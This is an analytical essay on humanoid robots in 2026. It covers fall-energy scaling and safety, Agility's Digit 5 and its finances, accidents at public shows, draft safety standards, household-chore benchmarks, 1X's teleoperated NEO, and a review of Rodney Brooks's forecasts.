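Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but pressing one on a walking robot could bring the robot down on whoever pressed it. Brooks's company Rethink Robotics had a milder version of this problem, because its robots' arms could drop quickly when they lost power. Its engineers built a circuit that slowed the arms by using the current from a moving, unpowered motor as a brake. Brooks thinks something similar might work for a falling humanoid, but nobody has invented it yet.

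Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how Digit, when it relied on an external safety controller, would fall if communication with the controller failed. Engineers then put a separate safety computer on board and added a "category 1 stop", which keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped without falling over, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains. This handles a lost signal or a software fault, but a controlled stop still needs working motors and a charged battery.

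### How the danger grows with size

Brooks has walked within centimetres of half-sized humanoids and felt quite safe. His argument about full-size ones starts with how mass scales. If you multiply every length in a robot by *s*, its mass is multiplied by *s*³, so a robot 50% taller has 3.375 times the mass and one twice as tall has eight times. He then cites F = ma and concludes that the bigger robot needs *s*³ times as much energy.

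The last step is a mistake, because F = ma gives the force. Energy is force multiplied by distance, and the distances are longer in a bigger robot too. For a simple fall, the energy is

E = mgh

where m is the mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and h is how far the robot's centre of mass drops. Mass grows as *s*³ and height as *s*, so the energy grows as *s*⁴.

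| Size | Mass | Energy of a simple fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |

The mistake makes Brooks's case look weaker than it is. He also notes that a limb's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only as *s*², so a big robot may need proportionally thicker legs and weigh even more.

In his January 2026 scorecard he wrote that the danger is roughly proportional to the cube of the robot's weight, but his argument is about the cube of its length. If two robots have the same shape and one weighs twice as much, the heavier one falls with about 2.5 times the energy, not the eight times his wording implies.

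Robots on sale aren't scaled copies of each other, and a manufacturer can make one lighter without making it shorter. If a robot's centre of mass drops 0.9 metres in a fall, a 30 kg robot releases about 265 joules and a 70 kg robot about 617. Halving every dimension of the 70 kg robot would cut the energy to 39 joules, but the robot would weigh less than nine kilograms and be too short to reach a kitchen cupboard. The small humanoids that seem so harmless at trade shows release less energy when they fall because they are short as well as light.

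These calculations leave out the energy from the motors, which is Brooks's main worry. In an invented example, motors delivering 1,000 watts for 0.3 seconds would add 300 joules, more than the energy of the lighter robot's fall.

They also don't account for how the energy reaches a person. A 70 kg adult who trips releases the same 617 joules, but adults are fairly soft and try not to land on anyone. If a 1.8-metre robot topples like a rigid pole, its head reaches the floor at about seven metres per second, whatever the robot weighs. The overall risk also depends on how often humanoids fall, and Brooks gives no figure for that.

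### What a lighter robot gives up

Many manufacturers are introducing lightweight humanoids, which Brooks takes as a sign that they have reached the same conclusion about safety. But he says these robots can't carry much and can't support an elderly person who needs help walking or getting out of bed. Care at home is one of the main arguments for giving robots a human shape.

Balance is part of the difficulty. A standing robot has to keep the combined centre of mass of itself and its load above its feet. If a 30 kg robot holds a 20 kg load half a metre in front of its ankles, the combined centre moves forward by 20 centimetres, probably beyond its toes. For a 70 kg robot, it moves 11 centimetres. The lighter robot can lean back to compensate but has less room for error, and a person who stumbles against it is a much less predictable load than a box.

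Softer robots are another possibility. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies, most of them about physical safety, including parts that give way on contact and control systems that cope with falls. Padding helps because the average force of an impact is the energy divided by the stopping distance. Stopping over five centimetres instead of one cuts the force to a fifth. Padding doesn't make the robot weaker, but it adds bulk.

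Soft joints are more of a compromise, since a joint that gives way when it hits you may also give way when you lean on it. They would also clash with current balance controllers, which Brooks says rely on a very stiff body. A commenter on his essay, evidently writing for Agility, said older Digits had fibreglass springs in their legs, but motors can now imitate them. This makes the robot easier to control and build. However, an imitation spring stops working when the power fails.

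Brooks prefers wheeled robots, which his company Robust.AI sells. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, also describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots with wheels. Brooks expects future humanoids to have two wheels at first and maybe more later. But a robot balancing on two wheels can fall over when it loses power, just like one on legs. The ISO draft covers both legged robots and those that balance on wheels.

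A robot with a wide four-wheeled base and a heavy battery near the floor is much safer than a walking one, and the extra weight helps keep it upright. It can't climb stairs, so people in flats may get a safe and reasonably strong household robot well before people in two-storey houses do. Levine's forecast doesn't require legs, so it could still be correct even if Brooks is right about walking robots.

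### Agility's plan to remove the barriers

The Agility commenter also answered Brooks on safety. Agility was keeping its robots in workcells, enclosures that separate them from workers and that the industry already accepts. The commenter said a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely leave the workcell in industrial settings "remains a conservative timeline". Brooks replied that every future timeline is conservative until it proves otherwise, and advised against expecting the robot soon.

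The comment was made after the essay came out in September 2025, so the deadline is autumn 2027 at the latest. It could be earlier, because the commenter seemed to be describing a plan already under way.

Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026, about a year after the essay. Claims Journal reports that the company designed it to work near people without the barriers that earlier Digits needed. The robot uses cameras and an onboard computer to detect people. Tangermann (2026) writes in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that when it detects someone, it moves out of the way, stands still or drops into a seated position. Sitting down is sensible because a robot close to the floor has much less energy to release in a fall.

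NVIDIA, which supplies the new Digit's computer, said in 2026 that the robot's safety software and AI components still had to go through NVIDIA's inspection laboratory before final certification by a third party. Agility Robotics had reported in November 2025 that an earlier Digit, which worked behind barriers, had passed a safety field inspection recognised by OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator.

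Digit 5 will be harder to certify than a robot behind a plexiglass wall, because the wall protects people whether or not the robot detects them, while Digit 5 has to detect them every time. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements.

Agility calls its goal "cooperative safety", which means sharing a space with people while keeping a safe distance from them. This is close to Brooks's advice, except that the robot is responsible for keeping the distance. Success would refute the claim in his essay that nobody will certify humanoids for areas with people in them until someone builds a much safer kind of walking robot, but not his ten-year forecast about close proximity. A robot that sits down whenever someone approaches could be very useful in a warehouse, but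 in a small kitchen it would spend much of the day sitting down, and it couldn't help anyone out of bed.

### Injuries so far

The best-documented accidents have happened at public shows. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, reported for the Asia Business Daily that a Unitree G1 performing a martial-arts routine at an amusement park in Xinjiang hit a kindergarten boy in the stomach with a spinning kick when he leaned in. He doubled over in pain but reportedly wasn't seriously hurt. In March 2026 another G1 had injured a child with a swinging arm while dancing at a festival in Shanxi.

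The G1 is one of the smaller humanoids, the kind people feel safe around. In both accidents a G1 hurt a child while performing a routine, without falling over, so Brooks's scaling argument doesn't explain them. The engineers said the robot in Xinjiang had been working "as intended", according to Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*. If so, what they intended was unsafe, because the robot was doing spinning kicks near a crowd with no effective way of stopping for a child. A barrier or a working system for detecting people would probably have prevented that injury. A wheeled robot with the same arms could have caused the injury in Shanxi.

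Agility argues that companies whose demonstration robots hit people haven't made safety a priority. It competes with those companies, but on this evidence its criticism seems fair. Its co-founder told US senators that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data" (Shelton, 2026, *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*). He also said that security researchers had found a flaw in a Chinese humanoid that would let someone take it over remotely, a danger that lighter legs or better balance would not reduce.

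### The rules are still drafts

Nobody has finished an international safety standard for balancing robots. The ISO project was a working draft in June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's website, and has since become a committee draft, which still faces further rounds of comments and voting. According to a guide reported in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), none of five ISO documents relevant to humanoids and other legged robots had been published by September 2026. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so manufacturers may have to show that their robots comply without a finished standard to follow.

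The United States is at an earlier stage. In November 2026 NIOSH, the federal institute for research on workplace safety, asked the public eight questions about humanoids, including which hazards to workers matter most. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that NIOSH proposed no new rules.

China has moved faster. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that the country's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They suggest a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half an adult's strolling pace. Under the standards, robots for heavy work should also be able to move loads of 15 kg or more.

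The speed limit would make collisions gentler but do almost nothing to make falls safer. A 70 kg robot moving at 0.5 metres per second has about nine joules of kinetic energy, compared with the 617 joules it would release by falling over. The recommended 15 kg load also favours heavier robots, which can carry it more easily without tipping but release more energy if they fall.

None of this work will soon settle the rules for walking robots in homes. The ISO draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It explicitly leaves out household robots and refers manufacturers to other standards, such as ISO 13482. Agility, which hopes to reach homes eventually, says robots will need far more advanced safety technology there than in factories, and more evidence that it works.

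## Robots in homes and workplaces in 2026, measured against the forecasts

The unfinished safety rules have probably kept few robots out of homes so far, because hardly any robot does enough housework by itself to be worth having. Warehouses and factories have more humanoids, but far fewer do useful work than the shipment figures suggest.

### Six chores and how far robots have got

In February 2026 Epoch AI published a survey of what robots could do with nobody controlling them. For each task, Rivière and Denain looked for the robot that did it best, humanoid or not, and then placed the task at one of five levels:

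- Early research stage: robots have managed only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or role.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially and have proved worth the money.

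Six of the tasks were household chores, and none rated higher than "validated in lab".

| Chore | Rating in February 2026 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Commercial use on the full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom and make the bed | Validated in lab | Reliable success at the first try |
| Clean a kitchen after a meal | Significant limits in lab | One robot that could do the whole job |
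| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | Getting the bag out of an indoor bin and closing it |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Keeping water off the leaves and the floor |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Pasta, salad, and learning a recipe from a few examples |

Laundry and tidying came out ahead mainly because robots had done both in homes they hadn't seen. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its bedroom-tidying model had learned from about 104 homes, and in new ones it did almost as well as a model trained in the test homes.

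Robots could do only parts of the other chores. Figure's humanoid could load a dishwasher, add detergent and start the cycle, but it handled only larger items, not forks. Loki Robotics' wheeled robot took rubbish bags out of a building by lift, but with only one arm it couldn't close them. Hardly anyone had tested these skills in a second home. Rivière and Denain consider transferring skills to new homes and objects the main bottleneck, because no family will want to retrain its robot whenever it buys a new pan.

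Warehouse robots that pick up items of varying weight and fragility were already in production use, and roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put their reliability above 99%. A warehouse owner can arrange the building around the robot, but few families would accept that in their home.

Robots typically took three to ten times as long as a person. This is often acceptable in a home, since a robot that spends half an hour folding laundry while you are out still saves you the work. Speed matters more in cooking, because the onions will burn if the robot reaches the pan too late.

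These levels are a rough test of Levine's forecast. For his robot housekeeper to be on sale in 2030, robots must advance three levels at cleaning a kitchen and four at cooking in about four years. Laundry robots took 16 years to get from folding towels at Berkeley to working in a San Francisco laundromat. Levine expects faster progress on the remaining chores because they can share one pretrained model, and future ratings for kitchen cleaning and cooking will be a way to check that.

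### What has changed since February

Some of the ratings are already out of date. Two weeks after Epoch AI's survey, Physical Intelligence and Weave reported on their laundromat robots, which fold ordinary clothes. That looks like a pilot deployment, even with the remote help. DYNA Robotics had gone further, but with identical towels, which are much easier to fold than a family's washing. Its robots folded over 200,000 for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels passed inspection.

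π0.7's success with a bin bag and vegetables in April went some way towards filling gaps in the rubbish and cooking tasks, in two months. Tidying has a firmer number than it did, the 56% from Figure's home trials. If that counts as "reasonable reliability", the word "validated" was a bit generous.

*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026), published the same month, relays a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. That average depends heavily on which tasks are included and whether the robot has practised them. Physical Intelligence's robots, for example, scored 95% on T-shirts and 52% on Holson's chores. The 88% figure is therefore a poor guide to how a robot will do on any single chore, though it is a reasonable warning about a robot that has to do all of them.

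An Anthropic experiment offers some evidence on Levine's hope that language models will supply the common sense robots lack. Language models supervised a VLA, judging whether the movements it proposed would work. The combination did worse than the VLA alone, though the best supervisors closed most of the gap. The strongest models helped on tasks the VLA couldn't do by itself, which is mildly encouraging for Levine because a household robot needs judgement most when it is stuck. But a supervisor that makes the robot slightly worse at everything it already does well isn't ready for use in homes.

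Good measurements are scarce partly because they take so much work. Someone has to crumple the towel again after every attempt at folding it, whereas a chatbot can answer the same question a thousand times with almost no human effort. itcanthink's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes one attempt to share the work. RoboArena relies on volunteers to compare pairs of robot models, but some teams that signed up often failed to complete their evaluations.

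### NEO and the person in the headset

1X's NEO is the closest thing families can order to the general-purpose robot in the forecasts. It is about 1.7 metres tall, has a soft body and moves slowly. It can carry about 25 kg and runs for four hours on a charge. It costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent.

According to The Robot Report, 1X promised only that on its first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. None of these is among Epoch AI's six chores. 1X also advertised laundry and tidying, but owners can book a 1X employee to teleoperate the robot for any chore it hasn't learned. NEO is supposed to learn from these sessions. The employee can see inside the home, but owners can mark rooms as off limits and the software can blur people's faces.

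When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO before its launch in October 2025, it did none of the tasks autonomously, and Fortune (2025) added that it sometimes fell over. 1X has since improved that early hardware. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, July 2026) described new water-resistant hands that can sense touch and control their force, so 1X, at least, has accepted Brooks's view that cameras aren't enough. Vargas still thought NEO needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. In October, the Russian technology magazine Computerra (2026) still described a robot that works under an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

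It is hard to find out how many homes have a general-purpose robot. The first robots from 1X's factory in Hayward, California, were bound for the company's own laboratory and for internal home testing, according to a press release reprinted by ohsem.me. heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of the year as the target for the first private deliveries. 1X says in *NEO Factory* that the question it hears most is "Where is my NEO?" Contrary Research's *1X* reports that "initial consumer deployments" have started, but gives no number.

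If 1X had thousands of robots in customers' homes, it would presumably have said so. Most likely, it has delivered a few, or is about to, and will be able to claim that it kept its promise to ship in 2026. So few deliveries would provide almost no evidence about whether NEO can do housework.

1X also has to pay the operators. At $20 an hour, operating a customer's NEO for an hour a day would cost about $600 a month, more than the customer pays to rent the robot. An operator moving NEO's arms can handle only one robot at a time, unlike Waymo's remote advisers. 1X therefore has to make the robot more autonomous or limit how much operators help.

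The price looks about right for a robot that worked. Rivière and Denain think there would be a large market at around $20,000 for one that could fold laundry and clean with better than 90% reliability, which no company yet sells. A family that pays a weekly cleaner $175 a visit would recover the money in a little over two years.

Other general-purpose home robots are no further along. Sunday's robot was still in early testing in February. *美国版宇树，亏麻了* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that UBTech, a Chinese humanoid maker that has mostly sold to industry, said it began delivering its U1 series in small batches in September, but gives no figure for the batches. The robots that families buy in large numbers are still vacuums and lawn mowers, a combined market of about $10 billion a year.

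### What Agility's accounts show

Private robot companies choose which numbers to publish. Agility Robotics gave up much of that freedom on 5 November 2026, when it became the first company focused entirely on humanoids to list its shares in the United States. The deal raised about $465m before expenses, according to Rojas (2026) in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*.

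Two Chinese humanoid makers, Unitree and UBTech, are also listed, and Huxiu compared the three. The table uses Huxiu's figures, converted into dollars at the article's exchange rate.

| Company | Revenue, first half of 2026 | Net result, first half of 2026 | Humanoids sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBTech | About $191m | Loss of about $51m | 921 full-size ones in the first half of 2026 |
| Unitree | About $174m | Profit of about $41m | 5,215 in 2025 |
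| Agility | About $0.174m | Loss of about $362m | None in the first half of 2026 |

Unitree took in almost exactly a thousand times as much as Agility, though only about half of Unitree's revenue comes from humanoids. Agility's loss includes large payments in shares, and its operations used about $86m in cash over the six months. Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026) puts Agility's revenue for all of 2025 at $1.8m and its operating loss at nearly $140m.

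Unitree has the most profitable humanoid business of the three, but it depends largely on customers who are studying how to make humanoids useful rather than putting them to work. Research and education accounted for 73.6% of its humanoid revenue in the first three quarters of 2025, and industrial uses for only 9%.

Agility's customers do use its robots for work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) describes Digit taking plastic boxes called totes off mobile robots and putting them on a conveyor at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. GXO says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes there. Over the 28 months since the two companies signed their contract, 100,000 totes works out to about 120 a day. One of Ambi's parcel-sorting machines handles 120 packages in about 14 minutes. The jobs are different, and the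 true total may be well above 100,000, but neither GXO nor Agility has published a rate that would show how many totes Digit actually moves in a day.

*The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), Nexithon Technologies' trade analysis of Agility's filings, finds that Agility lists three robots at GXO. The German parts maker Schaeffler reports three in its American plants, while Agility's slides list eight. Toyota's Canadian factories have a contract for seven and were deploying three as of April. Agility reports about 98% accuracy for Digit "while on-task" at GXO, which excludes any time the robot spent waiting, charging or stuck.

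Agility also reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, spread over nine customer sites according to Quartz (2026). In his January scorecard, Brooks notes that one of Rethink's Sawyer robots had run for 35,236 hours when its Oregon factory retired it in late 2025. That is over half the total for Agility's whole fleet. Sawyer's work was easier because it didn't have to walk, but the comparison supports Brooks's view that it is hard to make money with legged robots.

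GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids but expects one in a couple of years. As a customer, he has no obvious reason to overstate how well the robots perform. GXO still plans to put Digits in two more warehouses in early 2027, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought they were useless.

#### A thousand robots on order

Agility advertises more than $300m in orders for its new Digit 5. According to Nexithon Technologies, these are a single order for 1,000 robots on three-year leases from a related party, meaning a customer with other ties to Agility. The order depends on the robot meeting agreed milestones and specifications. Agility designed its Oregon factory to make up to 10,000 robots a year and has so far built about ten Digit 5s.

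Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, calculates that each robot will bring in $100,000 a year, and worries that this is less than the $125,000 cost of a Digit 4's materials. The comparison is unfair to Agility, because the customer pays every year and Agility buys the materials once. Over three years a robot would bring in $300,000, more than twice the cost of its materials. Labour, repairs and support could still wipe out the difference, as could the robot wearing out early.

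At $100,000 a year, Agility's actual revenue for the first half of 2026 is what three or four robots would earn.

### How many humanoids are working

Worldwide estimates of humanoid robot numbers differ, partly because some count shipments and others count installations. *Media Monitor* put 2025 shipments at about 15,000. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robot-hand company LinkerBot, told Bloomberg that about 20,000 humanoids were installed that year, but that only the low thousands were working and buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment. Zhou sells parts to the industry, so he has little reason to understate the number.

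Bank of America forecast shipments of 90,000 humanoids in 2026, Fortune (2026) reported in March. That now looks high. HSBC's Helen Fang, who visited suppliers around a robot conference in Beijing, expects China to ship about three times as many as in 2025. Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids, so her forecast implies total shipments of roughly 45,000 to 60,000.

Fang thinks about half of the demand comes from factories, 30% from government and private programmes, and 20% from exhibitions and demonstrations. If she is right, factories will take more than 20,000 humanoids this year, several times as many as Zhou thought were working in 2025. But UBTech, which sells mainly to industry, sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, about 11% fewer than in the previous half-year. Factory demand can also include humanoids bought to test what they can do, even if they are never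 put to regular work.

Some workplace robots are doing real jobs. In an eight-hour trial, a robot from the Chinese company PIABOT completed 2,283 tasks without an error and cut the time to make a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. Its failure rate is therefore probably below 0.15%, far better than any household robot has achieved, though it was repeating a single task.

In November GXO signed a letter of intent with Apptronik, another American humanoid maker, for up to 1,000 robots over four years. A letter of intent normally doesn't commit anyone to buying anything, and the order for 1,000 Digits is conditional. Journalists will probably add the two figures and report 2,000 humanoids on order, which would be misleading.

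### Promises from executives

The executives' promises that have come due haven't done well.

Buntz (2025) reported in *The $15 billion bet* that by October 2025 Tesla had scaled back its plan to build 5,000 Optimus robots because of design problems with the hands and arms. Brooks had predicted that hands would cause trouble. Musk has since stood by a much larger forecast, made in a CNBC appearance summarised in humanoid.guide's *Elon Musk and Optimus*, that Tesla could be making about a million robots a year by 2030. Bank of America expects global shipments of 1.2 million humanoids that year, which already looks optimistic, and Tesla's million would be five-sixths of that total.

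NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly said in January 2026 that robots would reach human-level ability that year. With less than four weeks of the year left, π0.5's score of 47% in Xiang and colleagues' tests of everyday tasks suggests that robots are still far from that level. NVIDIA sells computers to robot makers, so Huang benefits from excitement about robots even if they arrive later than he forecast.

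Figure is easier to judge than most robot companies because it published the results of its home trials, so nobody has to rely on the claims of its chief executive, Brett Adcock.

Wang Xingxing of Unitree has given the clearest definition of a breakthrough. He says the industry's "ChatGPT moment" will come when a robot can walk into an unfamiliar home, take a simple spoken or typed instruction, and do most tasks successfully. *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots Near 'ChatGPT Moment'* (Jungco, 2026) reported in August that he thinks this is near. A day later, according to a headline in Fortune's *Home robots* section, the head of a "viral backflipping robot company", evidently Wang, said it was still years away. Both reports fit his earlier estimate of two or three years, so "near" is too vague to be of much use as a forecast.

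In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal quoted several executives who played down their own industry, and Brooks repeated the quotations in his scorecard. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave and seems to have learned from its time in the laundromat, said that humanoids were "not yet well defined products" and compared them to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s.

### Brooks's twelve conditions

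In the same scorecard, Brooks listed twelve things you have to accept to believe what many executives at humanoid robot companies promise. Ten are shortcomings of their robots. The other two are promises that robots which now do no human jobs will do many or all of them within a few years, and that people will adopt the robots far faster than any earlier technology. The table covers nine of the shortcomings.

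| Brooks in January 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The robots have shown no practical work | Wrong, and already wrong then, because Digit had been moving totes since 2024 |
| They grasp painfully slowly, usually by pinching | Still largely true |
| They work by themselves in videos, but people teleoperate them in live demonstrations | True of NEO in 2025, but not of every company |
| Companies' plans for homes rely on teleoperation | True of 1X |
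| They are unsafe to be near when walking | Still true of full-size robots |
| They can't get up after a fall | Wrong for some models, such as Unitree's G1 |
| Their batteries last minutes, not hours | Wrong for NEO, if 1X's figure of four hours is right |
| They can't recharge themselves | Wrong for UBTech's Walker S2, which changes its own battery |
| They can't physically support an elderly person | Still true |

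The remaining shortcoming is that the companies hadn't shown many-fingered hands doing what people's hands do, such as finding an object by feel. More hands now have touch sensors, but this shortcoming is the hardest to assess because the hands' makers rarely publish success rates.

Brooks was already wrong about several of these when he wrote them. Unitree and UBTech had shown the G1 getting up and the Walker S2 changing its battery in 2025. He was describing the companies that make the grandest promises and would probably say he didn't mean Digit, but he wrote as if the list applied to humanoids in general. His errors concern batteries, charging and getting up, which are engineering problems that a company can solve once for every customer. The points that have held up are mostly about handling objects and being close to people, and they matter more in a home than in a warehouse.

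The last of Brooks's twelve conditions would be very hard to accept even if all ten shortcomings disappeared tomorrow. He cites an unnamed chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, since the United States has roughly 130 million households. If shipments grew by the same percentage each year between Bank of America's figures of 90,000 for 2026 and 1.2 million for 2030, the world would get about 2.4 million humanoids over those five years. Even if every one went to a different American home, they would reach less than 2% of households.

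Black reports that China shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, and that American regulators have added Chinese robots to an import ban list. Most humanoids now being shipped therefore wouldn't be allowed into the United States. Unless the ban changes, companies outside China, which now ship less than 3% of the world's humanoids, would have to build nearly all 13 million.
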